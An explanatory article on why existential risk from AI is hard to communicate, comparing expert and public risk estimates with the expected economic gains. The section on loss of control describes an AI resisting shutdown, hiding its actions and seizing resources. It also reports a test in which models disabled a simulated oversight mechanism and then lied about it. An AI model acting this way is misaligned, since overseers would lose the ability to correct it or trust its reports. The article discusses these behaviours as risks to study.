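# Why existential risk from AI is hard to communicate, and how perceived risk compares with perceived economic upside

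## What is meant by existential risk, perceived risk and economic upside

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it. Many of the people building AI today share it.

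In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). His estimate covered the next ten years, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*; he considered the risk from current systems low. Later that month, 73% of respondents in a US survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Meanwhile, companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure.

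This combination is odd partly because people use "risk", "concern" and "upside" to mean several things each, without distinguishing them. The rest of the oddity has to do with who gains from AI and who would bear the loss.

### Extinction and other permanent losses

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) originally defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The word "permanently" excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, since humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom added that this does not make such events acceptable.

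The philosopher Toby Ord later defined existential risk in terms of "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) adopt his definition in *The Economics of p(doom)* and specify that it covers both human extinction and survival in a drastically worse state with no way back to building a civilization.

The boundaries of the concept are still unclear. One question Greaves (2023) raises in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* is whether to judge a catastrophe by how history turns out or by how the prospects looked at the time. If a tyranny took over the world, looked unshakeable, and then collapsed after eighty years through luck, it would count as an existential catastrophe by the prospects on the day it took power, but not by the outcome.

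Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die. Most polls and economic models use it, presumably because it is easy to put into a question or an equation. Someone who gives a 5% chance to extinction and another 10% to permanent subjugation by machines should answer 5% to a survey about extinction risk and 15% to one about existential risk. Estimates can also cover different time spans. The slang term "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of the probability of disaster, usually refers to extinction by the end of the century, so such a figure should be adjusted before it is compared with Hubinger's ten-year estimate.

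The main argument that AI could kill everyone is about loss of control. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task. Engineers train these systems rather than writing their goals by hand, and they can neither fully predict nor fully control the behavior that training produces, so a system may end up pursuing something nobody intended. Whatever its goal, a system will usually get further with it by staying switched on and controlling more resources. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist shutdown, hide what it was doing, and compete with people for energy and raw materials, even if it had no hatred or consciousness. If it were also better than humans at planning and acting, they would have no obvious way to take back control, so they would have to get its goals right the first time.

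The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so where they are deployed. A skeptic needs to reject only one of these. Some experts think AI will never acquire the abilities, others think monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, and others find human extinction entirely plausible. On evidence published before December 2025, the expert panel judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, though it described early signs in laboratories. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. It is hard to warn the public about this risk because the danger lies mostly in systems that do not exist yet, there is no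 death toll to cite, and the evidence comes from staged tests and theory.

The other route is misuse, where the AI obeys a user who wants to do something terrible, such as make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make one. Growiec and Prettner leave misuse and accidents out of their model and note that the total risk must therefore be higher than the risk they analyze. The public seems to find misuse more believable than the other route. Commenting on the Quinnipiac University Poll, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill observed that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

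### Four things that "concern" can mean

Perceived risk is how likely or how bad people judge a danger to be, as opposed to how large it actually is. Survey researchers can measure it by asking people to estimate a probability, say whether they agree with a statement, say how worried they are, or rank the issue against others.

Dana is an invented survey respondent in the US with two children. One interviewer asks her for the probability that AI wipes out humanity this century, and she says 3%. Another asks how much she agrees, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". She picks 2, because 3% is not "likely". A third asks how concerned she is about AI as a threat to human survival, and she answers "very", because 3% is an appalling risk for her children to face. The last asks which problems facing the country matter most to her. She names the cost of housing first,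 then health insurance, then schools, and ranks AI ninth.

Dana has not contradicted herself, but a newspaper could report from the same interviews that she thinks extinction is improbable, that she rejects the idea, that it frightens her, or that she hardly cares. A candidate for Congress who saw only the third answer would think AI safety could win votes, but after seeing the fourth would go back to talking about rent. The fourth answer measures what political scientists call salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people care about. Salience probably matters most in an election, whereas an economist weighing costs against benefits needs the first answer, about probability.

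Published measures often blend these meanings. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses the same sentence that Dana rejected. It calculates each person's perceived risk by averaging their rating of that sentence with their ratings of three others, about AI or robots harming them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Someone who gives extinction a 2 and each of the other statements a 6 scores 5, which is above the midpoint of the scale, and so counts as seeing considerable risk while thinking extinction unlikely. The score is a reasonable measure of general unease about AI, but a high score doesn't show that someone believes in extinction.

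*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that people are much more concerned about immediate harms (damage that AI does now or soon, such as biased decisions) than about existential ones. This finding only ranks the two concerns, so people could still be very concerned about both.

### Why some dangers frighten people more than others

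Textbooks define perceived risk as how bad an outcome would be multiplied by how likely it seems. From the 1970s on, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate long lists of hazards and looked for what the frightening ones had in common. They found that the number of people a hazard kills each year is a poor guide to how risky the public thinks it is, and that dread and unfamiliarity are better guides. Slovic's summary of this work, *Perception of risk* (1987), became the standard reference.

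A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic, unfair in whom it hits, hard to reduce, dangerous to future generations and involuntary. It scores high on unfamiliarity if people do not know it well and cannot observe it, and if its effects come late. The review *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* adds a third dimension, the number of people exposed. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list of such factors that Slovic reviewed, contrasts West Nile virus with fine-particle pollution, the soot and dust in the air. The virus was new, uncertain and much talked about, and people in some areas feared it a lot. The pollution is chronic and few people think about it, so fear of it stays low relative to the harm that scientists attribute to it.

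People can also dread an outcome they think is unlikely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* points to the usual example, nuclear war, which people dread intensely but consider fairly unlikely. Dana is likewise "very concerned" but puts the probability at 3%.

Extinction by AI seems to have nearly every feature on Slovic's list of what makes a risk frightening. It is fatal and catastrophic, hardly anyone has agreed to run the risk, and nobody has ever observed it. This makes it easy to understand why large majorities report concern, but harder to understand why the concern has so little effect. That is possibly because most people's contact with AI is a chatbot that helps with their email, which they chose to use, know well and find useful. Benefits can outweigh dread, as when parents accept vaccines despite several features that raise fear. If people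 judge "AI" by the product on their phone, they may associate the dread with films and not with the product. This is a conjecture, and the ratings research does not settle it.

The size of a risk should also affect whether people accept it. According to the same risk-communication review, there is some evidence that people disregard an annual risk of death of one in a million, while most find one in a thousand or one in a hundred unacceptable. Hubinger's 10% over ten years, spread evenly, is about one in a hundred per year. Anyone who believed that figure and judged it as people judge other dangers would find the risk from AI unacceptable. Evidently, most people either do not believe the figure or do not judge it that way.

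### Putting danger and profit in the same unit

Economic upside is the income, profit or growth that people expect from AI, and expectations vary widely. Growiec and Prettner think that once machines can do all essential work, output could grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times as fast as the world economy has grown in the past. Other economists regard hopes of explosive growth and fears of extinction as equally overblown. Comparing any such gain with a risk of death requires putting a price on that risk, as governments already do when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

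The value of a statistical life is the sum that people or governments will pay to prevent one expected death. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an explainer by the US Environmental Protection Agency, works through an example. Imagine 100,000 people, each of whom could lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group, that means one death fewer on average. If the average person would pay $100 for this, the group would pay

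$$100{,}000 \times \$100 = \$10 \text{ million}$$

to prevent one death. No one in the group has put a price on any particular person, and no one knows whose life the money would save. The agency itself disliked the phrase, which it thought could make people imagine a mugger demanding their money or their life, and proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead. The estimates come from ordinary behavior and from surveys: what buyers spend on smoke detectors and safer cars, for instance, or how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

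Ten million dollars is a rounded figure for the United States and is now slightly low. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Part of the increase reflects rising incomes, since richer people pay more for safety. For the same reason, the figure would be smaller in a poorer country.

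In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death from extinction worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year.

Environmental rules typically change a person's risk of dying by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and the method suits risks of about that size. Applied to a 10% risk, it implies that each person would pay $1 million, which most people do not have. It also counts only people now alive, so the price excludes the loss of every later generation, which troubles Bostrom and Ord most, unless someone adds it.

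The sum of costs and benefits can be positive for society but negative for a company, or the reverse. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who make a decision and profit from it. The usual example is a factory that saves money by venting smoke that its neighbors breathe.

An example with invented numbers shows how far an AI company's incentives can differ from the country's. Suppose a company expects $50 billion in profit from a new model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and its customers would gain another $150 billion. At $10 million per life, the expected loss for some 340 million Americans alone is $340 billion. That exceeds the combined gain of $200 billion, so the country should want the project stopped. But if 10,000 people own or run the company, and they value their own lives at the same rate, their share of the expected loss is $10 million,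 against $50 billion in profit. They could sincerely fear for their lives and still expect to gain far more than they lose by continuing.

Stopping unilaterally would not help much either. The company would give up its $50 billion, and if a competitor built the same model a year later, the 1 in 10,000 chance would return. Growiec and Prettner see similar pressure in both the development and the use of AI: a firm that would prefer people to make its decisions may have to let machines make them, because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper.

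## What AI researchers estimate, and how far the public differs

Hubinger gave only his own opinion. The most quoted figure for AI researchers as a group comes from a survey that Katja Grace of the research organization AI Impacts ran with colleagues in October 2023. They emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for taking part. The emails reached about 18,500 working addresses and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, so the figure may be out of date.

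### How one survey produced several answers

The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median, halfway along the list, is 5%. The mean is

$$\frac{0+0+1+2+5+5+10+20+50+70}{10} = 16.3\%$$

and the last two people supply 12 of those 16 points. The real answers had roughly this shape, with a crowd near the bottom and a long tail of very worried people. The median describes someone in the middle of the profession and would stay the same if the two most worried researchers said 100%. The mean would rise to 24%.

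Grace and colleagues also varied the wording, and each respondent saw one of three versions at random.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

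Respondents gave higher estimates when asked about losing control of AI than when asked the general question. The estimates for losing control should have been lower, because it is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions, but a disaster apparently seems likelier when the question includes a mechanism.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. If anything, the assumption should have raised the estimates. Perhaps people give disaster a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities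 to good outcomes.

Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents asked when machines could outperform people at every task gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when machines could do every occupation gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years. They warn against treating any of these forecasts as reliable. The survey does establish fairly well that serious worry about extinction was common among AI researchers in 2023, and not limited to a few famous ones.

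Scientific American's critical article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement, funded the work. This raises the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace responds in *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found that the median was 5% even among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so a surplus of activists cannot have produced the headline figure. This is a good defense of the median, but the mean is more vulnerable to such a bias, because a few dozen extra people answering 80% or 90% would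 raise it noticeably.

Grace also concedes that the question covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote that they were thinking of outcomes other than extinction. The 5% is therefore an estimate of something close to existential risk, although newspapers usually report it as the chance that everyone dies.

### Newer estimates

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote the *FAQ* in late 2025. The newest figures come from other groups, which surveyed different people and asked about different outcomes.

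The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly polls a panel of AI experts. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The median rises to 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The corresponding medians for a catastrophe by 2030 are 0.08% and 1%. The survey's definition of catastrophe includes a disaster that kills 900 million people and spares everyone else, so the same experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability. A peaceful but permanent takeover by machines would not count. Because of this definition,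 the answers don't show whether experts have become more worried since 2023.

People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people attending a private summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought disempowerment was the bigger danger. The organizers acknowledge that most people at such a summit chose their careers because they already thought the risk was large.

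*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that used almost the same question as Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was ten times the median in Grace and colleagues' survey. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the main reason for the difference is probably that people who attend an event on AI and extinction tend to be worried about it.

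### Whether skeptics know the arguments

One explanation for the spread is that many AI experts have never studied the case for concern. Field (2025) tested what they know in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 took part. Most of those emailed were authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project.

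Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the step in the loss-of-control argument about an AI staying switched on and gaining resources. The better respondents knew it, the less they tended to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

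Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching the concepts should raise concern. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have a reason to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which is consistent with either explanation. It is also small, since familiarity accounts for only roughly 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety. These people know the terms from their jobs and presumably took the jobs because they were worried, so they could account for part of the correlation.

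Field's survey included a small experiment in which participants read a short passage, either the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, and the differences were too small to establish any effect. This counts somewhat against ignorance as the main cause, although participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 people got past that stage. The 2023 survey points in a similar direction, since even researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%. Those who had thought a lot about them gave a median of 9%, which could reflect learning or self-selection.

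A better test would use skeptics who certainly know the arguments, and a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022 included some. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to argue in teams, with cash prizes for accuracy, and converge on good estimates, but they did not converge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the tournament's median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

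In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's case well. Many participants who changed their estimates did not credit the arguments for the change.

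These skeptics knew the arguments and still rejected them. The organizers had picked them for their skepticism, so they are a poor guide to how an engineer new to the subject would respond, and such an engineer might well change their mind. Still, explaining instrumental convergence to every machine-learning researcher would probably leave much of the disagreement in place.

### What the skeptics believe

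The skeptics in the follow-up study also expected AI to become highly capable. Their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But they expected much smaller consequences. When Forecasting Research Institute staff asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

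The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and that killing every last human would be difficult even for a very capable system, particularly one without strong physical abilities. They had more faith that society would respond to danger in time. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future, with some reason. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has a chance of

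$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

Some of them said they would update on real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

The concerned group responded to the point about many steps by arguing that survival also requires many things to go right. They also started from a different precedent, the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They saw the arrival of something more intelligent as the relevant comparison, and took little comfort from the slow pace of ordinary history.

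Field's respondents raised more technical objections. Several doubted that current methods could produce general intelligence, and one pointed out that language models have no motivations of their own. Another complained about forecasts that extend a line on a graph as if progress could never level off. A participant who had read one of the warnings wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

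Much of the dispute is about timing. When the two groups in the follow-up considered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Their underlying views are therefore closer than their estimates of 0.12% and 20% by 2100 imply, though a politician who faces voters every few years would respond very differently to a risk by 2100 than to one by 3000.

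No group of forecasters yet has a track record that justifies trusting its estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared predictions made in 2022 on 38 questions with events up to mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both underestimated how fast AI would progress. That error counts somewhat more against people who assume the world will change slowly, though accuracy over three years is weak evidence of accuracy over the rest of the century.

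### Experts expect more harm and more good than the public does

Experts gave a higher probability than the public for the only danger on which the 2026 panel allows a direct comparison. Forecasting Research Institute staff asked for the probability that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The public group was mostly keen participants from earlier studies, reweighted to match the US population, so a less engaged sample might answer differently.

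In 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys that put the same questions to AI experts and US adults, and the experts were far more optimistic about AI's effects. In the 2023 survey of researchers, 68% thought that good outcomes from machines able to do everything were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the expert panel also expects large gains in health and income. The forecasters doubt that people will feel more satisfied with their lives, partly because they doubt that the wealth will be widely shared.

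Experts probably expect both more benefit and more harm than the public does because they think AI will become more powerful. A technology that can transform medicine can presumably also do enormous damage. Someone who pictures a slightly better chatbot won't expect it to cure cancer or cause mass death, and will mostly think about jobs and schoolwork.

This makes it harder for experts to be believed. Someone who hears a scientist say that AI may cure her mother's illness and may also kill her children could reasonably suspect that the scientist doesn't believe one of those claims. Many researchers also doubt the public's fears. In a 2023 survey, 55% of those who answered a question on the subject said that people's concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet nearly half of those who saw the survey's plain extinction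 question put the probability at 10% or more.

### Why the disagreement is itself an obstacle

A median estimate of 5% among AI researchers can reflect close agreement or wide disagreement. If a minister's ten advisers each independently arrived at about 5%, as engineers might for the failure of a bridge, she can use the number. If they gave the ten answers in the earlier example, from 0 to 70%, most of them think some of their colleagues are badly wrong. She then needs to know what the estimates of 50% and 70% are based on, and whether the advisers who answered zero have examined the question. The actual survey resembles the second case, since even the middle half of the answers to the plain question spread across 19 percentage points.

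Journalists rarely report survey medians. They usually quote individuals, and well-known people have given estimates across almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists second-hand estimates that include 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Field adds Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, at effectively zero. Such figures often have conditions that people leave out when they repeat them. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated time limit, whereas Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two estimates can't be compared directly with each other or with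 Hubinger's "above 10%" within ten years, because their time limits and conditions differ.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. A minister's assistant who asked several models would probably think the question was fairly settled, even though experts disagree widely.

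Any comparison with economic gains depends heavily on which risk estimate is used. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk would be worth $38,000 to each person. The researchers' median of 5% gives $500,000, and their mean gives $1.62 million. Officials could therefore cite a respectable source to justify either high or low spending on reducing the risk.

Experts disagree much less about what to do than about how large the risk is. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks were overstated. Many of the skeptics in the eight-week study considered their own forecasts worryingly high. Even a 0.38% risk means about 1.3 million expected deaths in the United States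 alone, an extraordinary figure for any other product. A minister who hears that expert estimates range from zero to near certainty may decide to wait until the experts agree, but by waiting she treats the risk as smaller than most of the skeptics do.

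## The 2023 extinction statement and the people who disagreed with it

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by more than 350 AI researchers, engineers and executives. The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Because it gives no probability of extinction, researchers who put the risk at 1% and those who put it at 50% could both sign it.

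### How the statement came about

The machine-learning professor David Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) describes a White House press conference at which the press secretary could not help laughing when a reporter asked about AI killing everyone on Earth.

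The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the statement. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that it went first to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the big AI companies, where employees signed too. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the writers of the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign, including Yann LeCun, who ran its AI research.

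The center wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the risk seriously. Plenty of researchers were already worried but could easily assume that few of their colleagues were. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. The list of names mattered more than any argument, so Hendrycks left out whatever might deter people from signing. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks also worried that people would object to small details in a longer text.

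### What the pause letter asked for

Hendrycks had a recent example of a longer text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilization.

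Each of these details gave somebody a reason to refuse. Within ten days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the organizers did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer pointed out that the 22-word extinction statement has even less nuance but doesn't mention a pause.

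Meyer suspected that executives liked the statement because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. That is only partly fair, because Altman did back some remedies. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, and he also supported government licenses for the most advanced models. He did not back any remedy that would have stopped his company's work for half a year. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that the regulations these executives favored would further cement their power.

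Naming a remedy put off the executives much more than it did the public. In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. Support in a YouGov poll the same month ranged from 57% to 61%, depending on whether the question mentioned the letter's signers, their critics or neither. The statement, which named no remedy, got similar support in June.

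### Why a quarter of Americans disagreed

On June 2 and 3, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, whether they agreed with the statement. After adjusting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites 70% agreement with the statement among US voters in July 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At the public event, held at Harvard in 2026, 93% agreed before the talk began.

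Rethink Priorities then recruited another 1,101 Americans from Prolific and asked them to explain their answers in a few words. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyzes the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments by theme, and a second reviewed the sorting. A comment could fall under more than one theme.

The most common objection, in 36% of comments, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. In 23.4%, people denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 21.6% they said it was not a threat yet. One respondent concluded that the danger was not close because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Fewer people thought that AI would stay under human control (8.8%) or that it could not cause harm, typically because it has no feelings or consciousness (5%).

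Only 8.8% of comments mentioned benefits, which suggests that few people rejected the statement because they thought prosperity was worth the risk of extinction. Yet in the April poll, 48% thought AI would do more good than harm, and 31% thought the reverse.

About half of the comments concerned AI's rank or timing (36 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7%, since 7.9% made both objections). This was partly because the statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents responded directly to that comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Someone who thinks AI deserves a tenth of the effort that goes into preventing nuclear war could reasonably disagree with the statement and still want that effort made.

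Sixty percent of adults under 30 told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65. Yet Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the statement among people aged 18 to 24. Among those who disagreed, the younger half cited other priorities more often in their comments (43.3% against 27.8%), while the older half more often denied that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%). Young people may therefore have found extinction believable but rejected the statement because they thought climate change should come first. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers looked for age differences after the fact and the "older half" of the sample starts at about 30.

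Respondents may also not know their own reasons, and may make up a respectable one on the spot. Someone who finds the idea of killer AI silly could write "climate change is more urgent" because it sounds more thoughtful, and answering that objection would then not change their mind. The sample was small, and the researchers did not weight it to match the population, so the percentages are a rough guide to which objections are common.

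Some scholars made the objection about timing more carefully. Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and asked whether the signers believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they said, the executives should shut down their data centers at once. If the danger was further off, as they thought most signers believed, other risks from AI should come first. But a danger can be twenty years away and still be urgent if preparing for it takes twenty years. Hendrycks made a similar point in the press release, noting that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The one-sentence statement was too short to include this argument, and many of the respondents who wrote "not yet" evidently saw no need to explain why a future danger could wait.

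### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, pollsters asked about AI and extinction in several ways, including through the statement. Daily Maverick (2023) carried a Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked whether AI posed risks to humanity. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) had people choose the most likely causes of extinction from a list. The results are dated, since ChatGPT was only months old and opinion has changed since, but they show how much people's answers depend on the form of the question.

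| What the pollsters asked in 2023 | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose risks to humanity? | Reuters/Ipsos, US, in Daily Maverick | 61% yes, 22% no |
| Do you agree with the extinction statement? | Rethink Priorities, US | 59% yes, 26% no |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, US | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Which causes of extinction are likeliest? (up to three) | YouGov, Britain | 17% AI, 55% nuclear war |
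| Which single cause is likeliest? | Rethink Priorities, US | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction by 2100? | Rethink Priorities, US | Commonest answer about 1%, median 15%, mean 26% |

These results are compatible, like the answers of Dana, the invented survey respondent. The YouGov poll that found 46% concerned about AI also found 66% concerned about nuclear weapons, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. Someone who is worried about all four but can name only one will probably name nuclear war.

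Even listing AI as an option seems to affect how many people choose it. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down three likely causes of extinction without giving them a list. About 9% mentioned AI, roughly half the share that had picked it from YouGov's list a year before. The share naming climate change was higher without the list, at 58% compared with 38%. Perhaps AI doesn't occur to people until someone suggests it, or perhaps they feel foolish writing it down.

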